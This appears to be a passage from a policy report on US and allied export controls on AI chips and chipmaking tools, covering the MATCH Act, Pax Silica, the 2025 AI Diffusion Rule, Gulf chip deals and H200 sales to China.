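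The EU's weakness is that Brussels writes the common list but national officials issue the licences, and they may approve every application. Article 9 of the EU's export regulation lets a member state control an unlisted item for reasons of public security or human rights, and the Netherlands relied on it in 2023. German officials told Allen and Goldston that Germany's export controls apply in principle to all countries and that it would need sanctions to single one out. In 2024 American officials asked Germany to stop Zeiss from shipping optical parts for advanced chip production to China, but the German government was reluctant.

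None of these governments has a real equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, so a company can often escape a control by moving production. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences to export certain chip-making chemicals to South Korea, and Japanese companies responded by making the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries. Export controls are also hard to apply to the work of skilled employees. An institute funded by the Taiwanese government found that Bitmain, a Chinese company, had used Taiwanese engineers working from home in Taiwan to help design controlled AI chips.

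Gaps in the law explain only part of the difference. Japan acted in 2023 under a 1949 statute, and Dutch ministers could already use Article 9. Taiwan had long kept a blacklist but added Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC only in June 2025. Allen and Goldston conclude that legal powers matter, but so do willingness and enforcement staff.

The legal gap is wider for AI safety. A government could argue that Article 9 lets it stop the export of a dangerous model on public security grounds, but export law governs only what leaves a country. An ally that wanted its developers to test models before releasing them at home would need a different kind of law.

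### Exemptions for countries that match

The United States rewards allies that adopt similar export controls by applying its own less strictly to their companies. A foreign-made product normally falls outside the EAR if American parts make up only a small share of its value. In October 2023 BIS reduced the permitted share to zero for certain DUV machines going to advanced factories in China, including ASML's older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, unless the exporting country controlled them itself. The Netherlands adopted a similar control on the two machines in September 2024, and ASML then applied to The Hague instead of Washington for licences to export them.

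That same month BIS created a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. It covers quantum computers, some advanced chip-making equipment and technology, and certain machines for 3D-printing metal. Exporters can ship these items without an individual licence to countries that BIS judges to have adopted equivalent controls. BIS keeps a table of which countries qualify for which items, so exporters may be able to ship quantum computers to an ally without a licence but still need one for chip equipment.

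The largest exemption came with the December 2024 rules. BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to foreign chip-making machines containing any chip of American origin, and it counted chips made with American machines as American. Allen and Goldston point out that this definition covers practically every chip in the world. BIS exempted equipment exported from more than 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan. South Korea was not among them, so its companies need American permission to sell China certain equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors use. BIS could exempt South Korea later if the country adopts equivalent controls.

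This is the nearest working example of the bargain that O'Keefe and Belfield propose for safe AI, in which countries with approved rules get easier supply. The evidence that it changes behaviour is mixed. The Netherlands and Japan had agreed to controls before the large exemption existed. South Korea amended its law in August 2024 to let it join controls outside Wassenaar, but by March 2025 it had not used the new power on advanced chip technology. Equivalence is also far easier to check for equipment controls than it would be for safety rules, because officials can compare two lists of equipment line by line.

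### The MATCH Act

By 2025 the main dispute was over servicing machines that Chinese factories already owned. Lithography machines need regular maintenance, spare parts and software updates. In February 2025 Trump administration officials reportedly asked Japan and the Netherlands to stop Tokyo Electron and ASML engineers from maintaining certain equipment in China. ChinaTalk's 2026 analysis *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* found that both companies could still service advanced tools in Chinese factories, while American toolmakers could not.

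In April 2026 members of both parties in Congress introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes two kinds of restriction in the bill. The first would bar sales of immersion lithography machines, the more capable DUV type, to any customer in China. Under the second, BIS would normally refuse licences to supply equipment, parts or technical support to five Chinese companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC) and all their subsidiaries and affiliates. In committee, sponsors dropped a countrywide ban on one type of etching machine.

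Allies would get a deadline:

1. Within 60 days of enactment, US agencies would identify the equipment and factories that the law covers.
2. Within 150 days, American negotiators would try to persuade the Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers to adopt equivalent controls. The administration could extend the talks by up to 90 days on certain conditions.
3. If the talks failed, Commerce would have to apply American controls to the allies' machines through the foreign direct product rule.

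If the President signed the bill at the end of December 2026, the 150 days would run out in late May 2027 and the extension in late August.

The bill hasn't passed, but it is close. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed in early December to add it to the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose consent was needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Negotiators softened one clause for the toolmakers, so that companies would need American permission to service restricted machines. Earlier drafts would have banned that work.

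Congress is considering two other bills alongside it. The AI Overwatch Act would stop Nvidia and its competitors from selling chips of the Blackwell generation or better to China for at least 18 months. It would also limit Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, which Commerce began to restrict in a November rule. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips by location or inventory.

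Writing the controls into a statute would make the threat to allies more credible, because no president could quietly drop it in return for a trade concession. It would also mean that the Commerce Department could exempt an ally for copying American controls on China, but not for requiring strict testing of AI models instead.

### Lost sales and the American reply

Zhang's *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (2026) reports that China accounted for 29.1% of ASML's net sales in 2025 and that the company expects about 20% in 2026. The MATCH Act could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Tokyo Electron earns an even larger share of its revenue in China.

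Dutch politicians object to the method as well as the cost. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who said that each country is responsible for its own security policy and called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" on 2 December, at a meeting with French President Macron. The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026) reported that Dutch members of parliament then wrote to Congress. Jetten also announced his own direct appeal. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", in a statement carried by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies'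 expense*.

Some Europeans also see a double standard, since Washington wants to stop European companies from selling chipmaking machines to China while still letting American companies sell some AI chips there. That complaint has lost some force because Nvidia has stopped selling its H200 chips in China, and the AI Overwatch Act would restrict sales of more advanced chips.

Supporters of the bill answer that it would end an unfair advantage for the allies' companies. American toolmakers already lose Chinese business that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026), called the bill critical to protecting American and allied dominance in advanced chips. Its sponsors add that Chinese companies can buy machines for an older factory and later move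 them to a more advanced one. Applying the controls to a company and all its affiliates would prevent this.

Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* cites an estimate that Chinese factories now hold 340 or more DUV machines, over twice as many as when 2023 ended. SMIC uses such machines to make Huawei's AI processors, which supports the case for tighter limits. But the article also reports that only about 40% of the chips on each wafer work, compared with the usual 80%, and that one analyst believes SMIC cannot make its circuits any smaller with its current tools. Existing controls may therefore already be limiting the quality of Chinese chips. More machines would mainly let China make more chips, which still matters to developers who can link many weaker ones together.

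A wider ban would also hurt buyers who have nothing to do with AI. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it needs DUV machines to expand production.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that the bill would push China to develop its own tools faster. Chinese suppliers' share of their home market for chip-making tools rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, which fits his argument. But Beijing was already funding domestic alternatives before the 2022 controls, so some of the rise would probably have happened anyway. The stronger point is that sales to China help fund the research that keeps ASML and Tokyo Electron ahead of their Chinese competitors, so an ally that gives up those sales may later have less to withhold.

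### Pax Silica

While Congress was preparing to compel allies, the State Department was recruiting them into a voluntary coalition on AI supply chains. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel. The US broadcaster VOA reports that its stated aim was to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance that suppliers could use to apply pressure. The State Department said it did not intend to isolate any country. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* also counts the United Kingdom among the first partners and describes the founding text as a non-binding declaration.

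The EU, the Netherlands, Germany and Greece signed a declaration on joining the US initiative Pax Silica on 23 June 2026, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. Helberg said that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Panama and Kazakhstan would join the same week, bringing the total to 24. Helberg presented the coalition as an alternative to projects such as the UN's Global Digital Compact, which in Helberg's view encourages countries to pay for wasteful duplicates of one another's technology.

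Europeans disagreed about what joining Pax Silica meant. French critics called it an attempt to "colonize Europe". *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the European Commission confirmed the declaration was a political statement without legal force. Congress kept advancing the MATCH Act, which would affect the Netherlands, even though the Netherlands had signed the declaration.

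On 15 November 2026 a smaller group signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. The ten signatories were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The EU, the Netherlands, Germany and Taiwan did not sign it, so the group lacks the home governments of both ASML and TSMC. The State Department's release, which Tulsa Today printed with the full text, lists five proposed working groups:

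- pro-innovation policy frameworks
- adoption of SI in key sectors
- supply chain cooperation across the SI stack, from materials and chips to software
- safe harbours and supply chain security hubs
- SI security and resilience

The signatories define "sensitive technologies" to include goods, software, materials and knowledge that are essential to AI supply chains and whose theft or illicit transfer would help a hostile power. Their definition of "critical infrastructure" ranges from ports and energy networks to digital platforms. They call protecting both a "shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. But they accept no export controls, inspections, deadlines or penalties, so nothing in the text would stop a signatory from selling a restricted machine. Agreeing on what is sensitive may still make it easier for governments to match their national lists later.

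The declaration does not address how AI models should behave, how developers should test them, or when developers should hold them back. It comes closest when it refers to technologies whose "unauthorized transfer or misuse" could threaten the participants' security. The working group on security and resilience could work on model testing, but the signatories have not asked it to.

That same month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American and Chinese officials would use talks around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of AI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. In September, the two governments had discussed a mechanism for reporting serious AI incidents, but it was not yet operating.

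## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and its security conditions

On 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security released its worldwide terms for selling advanced AI chips. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, capped the number of chips most countries could buy and listed what companies and governments could do to get more. It went further than any other US measure in offering chips in exchange for standards. Companies had until 15 May to comply, and until January 2026 to meet some of the hardest security requirements.

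The idea for the AI Diffusion Rule grew out of chip licensing in the Gulf. BIS had required licences for advanced chips going to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates since October 2023, partly because officials feared that Chinese companies were renting chips in foreign data centres or buying them through shell companies. The deal in which G42 cut its Chinese ties to get chips through Microsoft took months to negotiate. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the administration regarded the deal as a success but thought the method too slow to repeat country by country. It wanted standard terms that foreign governments and companies could read in advance.

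### Three groups of countries

BIS required a licence for advanced AI chips going anywhere in the world, including to close allies, but exempted buyers in 18 places: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS said it chose them because their governments had taken steps to prevent the diversion of advanced technology and their companies were likely to use AI in ways that served interests shared with the United States. Buyers there had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to companies from outside the group, and not to rent such companies enough computing power to train a frontier model. BIS asked nothing new of the 18 governments.

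The barred group consisted of Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. BIS would have continued to refuse most applications to supply them.

Every other country, about 150 according to Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), fell into a middle group and received a quota. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* points out that this put India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland in the same category as Yemen. The grouping also split the EU and NATO, with 17 of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, Greece, Portugal and the Baltic states, and 19 of NATO's 32 in the middle group.

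Where a company was headquartered mattered as much as where it built its data centre. A Polish company building in Germany would not have qualified for the German exemption, so it would have needed a licence for all but small orders.

### The quotas in chips

BIS set the quotas in total processing performance (TPP). Converting the national quota into H100s takes three steps:

1. Each country in the middle group could receive 790,000,000 TPP in total from 2025 to 2027.
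2. One H100 scores 15,840 TPP.
3. Dividing 790,000,000 by 15,840 gives 49,874.

The rule's quota for a country from 2025 through 2027 was equivalent to about 50,000 H100s, which CSIS priced at roughly $1.25 billion. BIS would normally have approved licences until a country reached its quota and refused them afterwards, so a country that used up its quota in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more.

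A buyer outside the barred group could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using its country's quota. The buyer had to certify that it had not already reached the limit, and the seller had to send the certificate to BIS. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the great majority of chip orders were this small, especially those from universities and medical institutions. The exemption would have helped buyers in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia, who until then had needed a licence for any purchase.

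| Who could receive the chips | Limit in TPP | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer, small orders, per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| One middle-group country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| The same country after its government signed an arrangement | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One approved company in one country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| The same company, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
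| The same company, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

CSIS calculated that the national quota would cover about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300 processors. These would do about as much calculation as 50,000 H100s. The quota would have been restrictive mainly because it was fixed while leading developers were increasing their training computation several times over each year, so it would have covered a shrinking share of what a frontier developer used.

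Even so, 50,000 H100s running at their theoretical peak speed could perform 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold at which BIS began to control AI models, in about 23 days. Real training runs are slower, but even at a third of peak speed this would take only ten weeks. A country that put its whole quota in one place could therefore have trained a model at the 2025 threshold. BIS expected the quota to keep middle-group countries from training frontier models, but that would have worked only if frontier models kept requiring more computation.

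### How companies and governments could get more

A company could avoid the national quota by becoming a "validated end user", a buyer that BIS has vetted in advance and that needs no licence for each shipment. BIS had opened this status to data centres in October 2024, and the new rule split it into universal and national versions.

Universal status would have let companies from the United States and the 18 favoured places build data centres anywhere outside the barred group, provided they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in the United States and the favoured places and no more than 7% in any other single country. American companies would also have had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of a million H100s could have put up to 250,000 of them in the middle group, with at most 70,000 in any one country.

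National status was open to companies from any country outside the barred group, one location at a time. Each company would have had its own quota, rising from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to 320,000 in 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose these figures to keep each company about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters needed to train the most advanced models. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* confirmed that chips going to validated companies would not count against the host country's quota.

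Applicants had to satisfy a list of 19 numbered paragraphs, which appears in full in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy in a database of AI laws. The main requirements were:

- **Cybersecurity:** meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level in the US government's security programme for cloud services, and have an accredited outside assessor confirm it every year.
- **Model weights:** keep the weights of frontier models on devices that no other organisation uses, and tightly restrict any connection through which someone could copy them out within six months.
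- **Buildings:** have no windows in server areas, keep guards on patrol around the clock or install an alarm system with a 15-minute response, and protect the chips against tampering and seizure.
- **Staff:** vet everyone who can enter alone, turn away people who have worked for the government, armed forces or intelligence services of a barred country, and run a programme to catch insiders.
- **Chinese ties:** stop relying on AI chips and advanced network equipment from companies in the barred group, and report investments by them.
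- **Reporting:** give BIS an inventory of chips at each site twice a year, keep records for five years and allow inspections. National applicants also had to name their customers.
- **Use:** train no frontier model outside the United States and the 18 favoured places without permission, and keep the chips away from censorship, unlawful surveillance and other human rights abuses.

A middle-group government could double its country's chip quota by giving assurances to Washington. The regulation required only a commitment to protect the chips in line with US national security interests. The White House described broader commitments, under which governments would align their export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States and build "shared values" on how to develop and use AI. The White House did not spell out those values, so any AI safety terms would have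 depended on each government's negotiation with Washington.

Doubling the quota was a modest reward. It allowed the whole country another 50,000 H100s, while a single validated company could eventually have held 320,000. A government's stronger motive might have been to make its companies eligible, but the conditions were unclear about whether eligibility depended on the government. One paragraph made national status available only if the company's government had an arrangement with Washington, while another provided only that officials might seek assurances from the host government first.

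### The control on model weights

The rule also contained the first US export controls on AI models, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. BIS required a licence to export the weights of any closed model (one whose weights are unpublished) trained with 10²⁶ or more calculations. No model had yet reached that threshold. Companies from the United States and the 18 favoured places were exempt, and could store weights even in middle-group countries if the building met the rules on cybersecurity and staff. BIS would normally have refused licences to other companies.

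BIS used the amount of computation used to train a model as a rough proxy for its abilities and promised to consider better measures. The threshold could also rise. The US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy were to assess how capable the best model with published weights was, and BIS would not control closed models weaker than that, because nobody would gain much by stealing one. Models with published weights were exempt, as was using any model over the internet.

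A new version of the foreign direct product rule extended the control to weights produced abroad on chips made with US technology. An Indian company that trained a frontier model in India would have needed a licence to move the weights to its own data centre in Singapore, and BIS would normally have refused it. The company could have avoided the control by publishing the weights. CSIS warned that this gave middle-group developers a reason to favour open models, where Chinese companies were already the most prolific contributors.

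BIS justified the control by describing what people might do with such models. A model trained on data about chemical compounds or biological sequences could give non-experts the protocols and troubleshooting advice to make a weapon cheaply. Officials also listed cyberattacks, military uses and mass surveillance. They wrote that existing models had shown "concerning capabilities", and that models trained with 10²⁶ calculations would significantly lower the barriers to such activities. A single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of the model.

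BIS did not ask developers to check whether a model had any of these abilities. A closed model trained with 10²⁶ calculations on weather data alone would have needed a licence, while a smaller one trained on virus genomes would not have fallen under this control.

### Security conditions with a safety purpose

Almost every condition in the rule was a security standard. FedRAMP High, the guards, the staff vetting, the inventories, the limits on Chinese equipment and the control on weights were all meant to prevent unauthorized access to chips or models. A validated company did not have to test its models for dangerous abilities, report accidents or hold back an unsafe release. The ban on using the chips for censorship and unlawful surveillance came closest to a safety standard because it addressed harm to people rather than theft. But it restricted how customers used the chips and set no requirements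 for testing or building models.

BIS argued that the scheme as a whole would help safety, because keeping the largest clusters and the most advanced weights in a few places would give people time to understand the risks of each generation of models and develop "safety mitigations" before the technology spread. Those who want to restrict AI to a small group make the same argument. It works only if developers use that time, which the rule did not oblige them to do. The closest federal duty was in Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, a week after BIS released the rule.

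The imbalance probably reflects which standards already existed. US agencies had written detailed security standards that accredited assessors knew how to check, so BIS could refer to them. It had no comparable standard for a safe model. BIS gave the AI Safety Institute a role in the rule only to help judge how capable the best open model was.

### The case for the rule

In the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule would keep the infrastructure for training frontier models in the United States and closely allied countries while spreading American AI around the world. Supporters also saw practical advantages. American cloud companies would act as gatekeepers in countries where BIS has few staff, and foreign companies that met the security conditions would no longer have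 to wait for a decision on each shipment.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security advisor in Trump's first term, praised the approach in the *Wall Street Journal*. The bipartisan House committee on the Chinese Communist Party urged the administration to go ahead.

IAPS, an AI policy think tank, notes in its *Comment on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Framework* that the heads of DeepSeek, Tencent and Alibaba had acknowledged the effect of US chip controls on their companies. This supports denying chips to China, but it does not show how much capping exports to Poland or India would have added beyond making smuggling harder.

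### The objections

Nvidia and Oracle, which sells cloud services, lobbied hardest against the rule. Oracle called it "by far history's worst government technology idea". Both had sales to lose, but industry critics also made the strategic argument that countries facing caps and paperwork would turn to Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent. Brookings warned that the limits would reduce demand for American chips and encourage other countries to build systems without them.

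Biden officials replied that China had few advanced chips to sell. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres abroad with its own AI chips, and Chinese buyers were still stockpiling and smuggling Western ones. Reuters' *How Nvidia's H200 Stacks Up Against Chinese AI Chips and Blackwell* puts Huawei's Ascend 910C at 12,032 in total processing performance (TPP), about three-quarters of the H200's score. The gap between individual chips was not enormous on that measure, so the officials' argument depended mostly on how few China could make. That argument was good in 2025 but would have weakened as Chinese factories expanded.

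Malaysia shows why the two sides found it hard to agree. CSIS expected the rule to hurt the country more than any other. Its data centre capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, and Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment there would probably have broken the 7% limit. But ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts of that capacity, which gave American officials good reason to worry about Chinese companies using American chips.

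Partners in the middle group objected instead to their placement. Poland and the Baltic states had firmly backed US security policy since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, yet they ranked below Ireland, which is not in NATO. The rule also cut across the EU's single market. Companies can normally move goods from Germany to Poland without permission, but moving a large batch of AI chips would have required US approval. All EU members apply the same export regulation, so differences in written law cannot explain the split. CSIS inferred that BIS had also judged how well each government enforced its controls and how willing it was to follow US controls.

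Defenders replied that the caps would affect only the few countries able to build very large data centres. CSIS answered that telling a country it is unlikely to lead in AI is quite different from forbidding it to try. It thought some middle-group countries might respond by building their own mid-range AI industries, which would make them less dependent on the United States without moving them closer to China.

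The regulation also contained no procedure for joining the 18, which was what most governments in the middle group wanted. A middle-group government that copied every American export control, or adopted the strictest model testing in the world, could expect at most a doubled quota.

### The decision not to enforce

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* notes that BIS promised a formal notice and a replacement. BIS, now under the Trump administration, said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. In effect, it accepted the objections of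 the chip sellers and the middle group.

The text remained in the regulations after the announcement. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025), checked on 28 July, still listed the 18 favoured places.

### What an unenforced rule can teach

Because nobody ever had to comply with the rule, it provides no direct evidence on whether quotas persuade foreign governments to change their conduct. The list of countries that had earned a doubled quota was empty in January 2025 and still empty in July, but this is weak evidence that governments were unwilling. Such talks take months, and the Carnegie Endowment had warned on the day of publication that the rule's survival was hard to predict. A government that expected the next president to drop the rule had good reason to wait. The best evidence that access to chips can persuade foreign parties to adopt security measures is still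 the G42 deal, which officials negotiated separately before the rule existed.

The rule shows how much BIS believed it could do under the 2018 Act. Without a new law from Congress, it set worldwide conditions on physical security, staffing, customers and human rights, and nobody challenged its authority in court. A later administration could add a requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities to these conditions. It would have a fair legal argument, because preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction is one of the Act's stated purposes.

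The design would still have been a poor way to spread safety standards among allies. Britain, France, Canada, Japan and South Korea, which have some of the strongest AI developers outside the United States and China, were among the 18, so BIS offered them almost unlimited chips without asking their governments for anything. The rule mainly put pressure on countries that wanted to host data centres, few of which were likely to train a frontier model that needed testing.

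## Selling chips and AI packages abroad on commercial terms

After BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, most countries could again buy advanced chips without any US condition. The worldwide licence requirement stayed in the regulations, but BIS applied it only to countries on certain restricted lists and to companies with a parent in China or another embargoed country, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). Poland, whose purchases the Diffusion Rule would have capped, could order as many chips as it could pay for. The Gulf monarchies, which had a great deal of money to offer, still needed licences because they were on a US list of missile proliferation concerns.

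### Chips for the Gulf

President Trump visited Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025 and announced large investment promises from each. Chip approvals followed over the next 18 months.

| Date | Buyer | Chips approved | Economic promises to the United States | Conditions made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | G42 (UAE) | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s or equivalent | $1.4 trillion national investment pledge | Unspecified security and reporting requirements |
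| November 2025 | Humain (Saudi Arabia) | Up to 35,000 GB300s or equivalent | Pledge of nearly $1 trillion | The same |
| July 2026 | UAE government, G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies | No stated limit | Matching investment in US AI infrastructure | G42 and Core42 lose their status in April 2027 unless BIS acts |
| November 2026 | Qatar | Up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028 | Economic partnership of at least $1.2 trillion | Controls on physical and remote access, and customer checks |

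Under the Diffusion Rule, a country in the middle group could have bought about 13,000 GB300s over three years. G42 alone could now buy 35,000. Qatar's 300,000 chips would be about 23 times the old quota if they were all GB300s, although Commerce did not say which chips it had approved. The old rule was not always stricter. A company that met the rule's 19 published requirements could eventually have held the equivalent of 320,000 H100s, more than twice what G42 received in November 2025.

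The larger change was that the terms became private. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* refers to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without listing any. In the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), analysts urged the department to publish them. Unless it does, other governments cannot copy the requirements, and outsiders cannot check whether G42 is meeting them. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) gives slightly more detail, mentioning controls on who can enter the buildings or use the chips remotely, and "Know Your Customer" checks on the people renting them. These are all security standards, and they would not cover every security risk, such as the strikes that hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the UAE in March 2026.

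The investment figures deserve some scepticism. Qatar's economy produces a little over $200 billion a year, so its promised partnership with the United States is worth more than five years of its output. Gulf investors have clearly invested some money, however. EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026) reports that Core42 is expanding a data centre in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts and has leased another 20 megawatts in Minneapolis. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

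It is harder to say whether this amounts to "matching" investment, and Commerce has not published a way to measure the match. Core42's two American sites would total 80 megawatts, while its parent's partners plan 1,000 megawatts for Stargate UAE, the first cluster on a new campus in Abu Dhabi.

In the July 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let the UAE government, G42, Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle, receive advanced chips in the UAE without individual licences. Other Emirati buyers still need individual licences. BIS also moved the UAE onto the list of America's closest export control partners. It cited the country's help during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran; its place as the largest US trading partner in the Middle East; its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States; and its own export controls.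 Only the last reason directly concerns the risk that the chips will be diverted. BIS's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) adds that the UAE had reaffirmed its promise of matching investment.

BIS also changed who decides which other companies can get licence-free chips in the UAE. The Commerce Secretary must decide on each application within 30 days after consulting the Secretary of State and the national security adviser. The rule gives no role to the Departments of Defense and Energy, which Commerce normally consults on export controls.

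The most unusual condition requires G42 and Core42 to apply again to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027. Export control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such language and did not know how G42 could comply. G42 might only have to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects the uncertainty to last "as long as the US sees commercial interest without evidence of risk". American ownership might make G42 easier to supervise, but it would not require G42 to test a model or protect its weights.

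Washington has also been unpredictable about whether it wants these data centres abroad. On 20 November 2026, Trump threatened to tax American companies that build them overseas, according to The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity for the* (2026). Three days later, Commerce announced the Qatar deal, under which two-thirds of the chips would go to data centres run by American companies.

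### The draft rule on large orders

In March 2026 Bloomberg reported that the administration wanted to extend this kind of bargain to other countries. According to AzerNEWS's *Qatar and Israel set to receive half a million AI chips*, which cites that report, Washington intended to allow very large chip exports only to allies that offered strict security guarantees and invested in AI in the United States.

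No such general rule had taken effect by early December. When BIS published its UAE rule in July, it was still enforcing the worldwide licence requirement only for the restricted lists. In November it extended licensing to five more countries because of the risk of diversion, and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. Washington still negotiated investment country by country. The results vary with a country's place on the lists. The Wall Street Journal's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's partners plan to install more than 200,000 of its processors in Israel by 2030. Exports to Israel need no licence on grounds of destination, so Commerce had no comparable opportunity to set terms.

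Unlike private deals, a general rule would have let governments read the terms in advance. It might also have kept more computing power in the United States, where it would be subject to any safety rules American regulators later imposed. But investment is a poor way to judge a buyer. Qatar can promise a trillion dollars whether or not its data centres are secure, while Estonia, whose annual output is less than $50 billion, could run excellent data centres and still not invest enough to qualify. Close allies would also have had to pay for something they already received without conditions.

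### H20 and H200 sales to China

During the same period, Washington was allowing chip sales to China while asking its allies to restrict theirs. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers to stay below the thresholds BIS set in October 2023. In April 2025 Commerce told the company that even this chip needed a licence, but it reversed that decision in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the reversal as a way to keep Chinese developers hooked on American technology. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from such sales in China.

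The legal basis was doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 Act forbids fees for licence applications. The arrangement was also likely to raise little money. Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia reported only about $50 million of H20 sales in the quarter ending in October 2025, 15% of which would be about $7.5 million.

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's total processing performance, and that the government would take 25%. BIS set out the terms in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which took effect on 15 January 2026. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse such sales. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption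 with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and a limit on memory speed. The exporter must show that:

- shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the number of the same chip shipped to American customers
- the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from American buyers
- the customer checks who uses the chips, including remotely, and names remote users with ties to China, Russia, Iran and several other countries
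- an independent laboratory in the United States has checked the chips' performance

The required laboratory tests check whether the chips are as weak as the exporter says, but nobody has to test the AI models that Chinese developers train on them.

The policy also gave the government a way to collect its 25%. BIS relaxed its review only for chips exported from the United States and kept the presumption of denial for those shipped from abroad. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so Nvidia had to import the chips into the United States first, where they are subject to the 25% duty under Section 232. A duty on imports avoids the constitutional ban on taxing exports.

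The cap still allowed a lot of computing power. If Nvidia had sold a million H200s to American customers, it could have sought licences for 500,000 to China. Those chips would have had about ten times the computing power that the Diffusion Rule allowed Poland over three years. BIS still presumed it would refuse licences for Chinese companies' data centres outside China, so a Chinese company had a better chance of receiving H200s in Shanghai than in Kuala Lumpur. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China.

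### Why allies noticed

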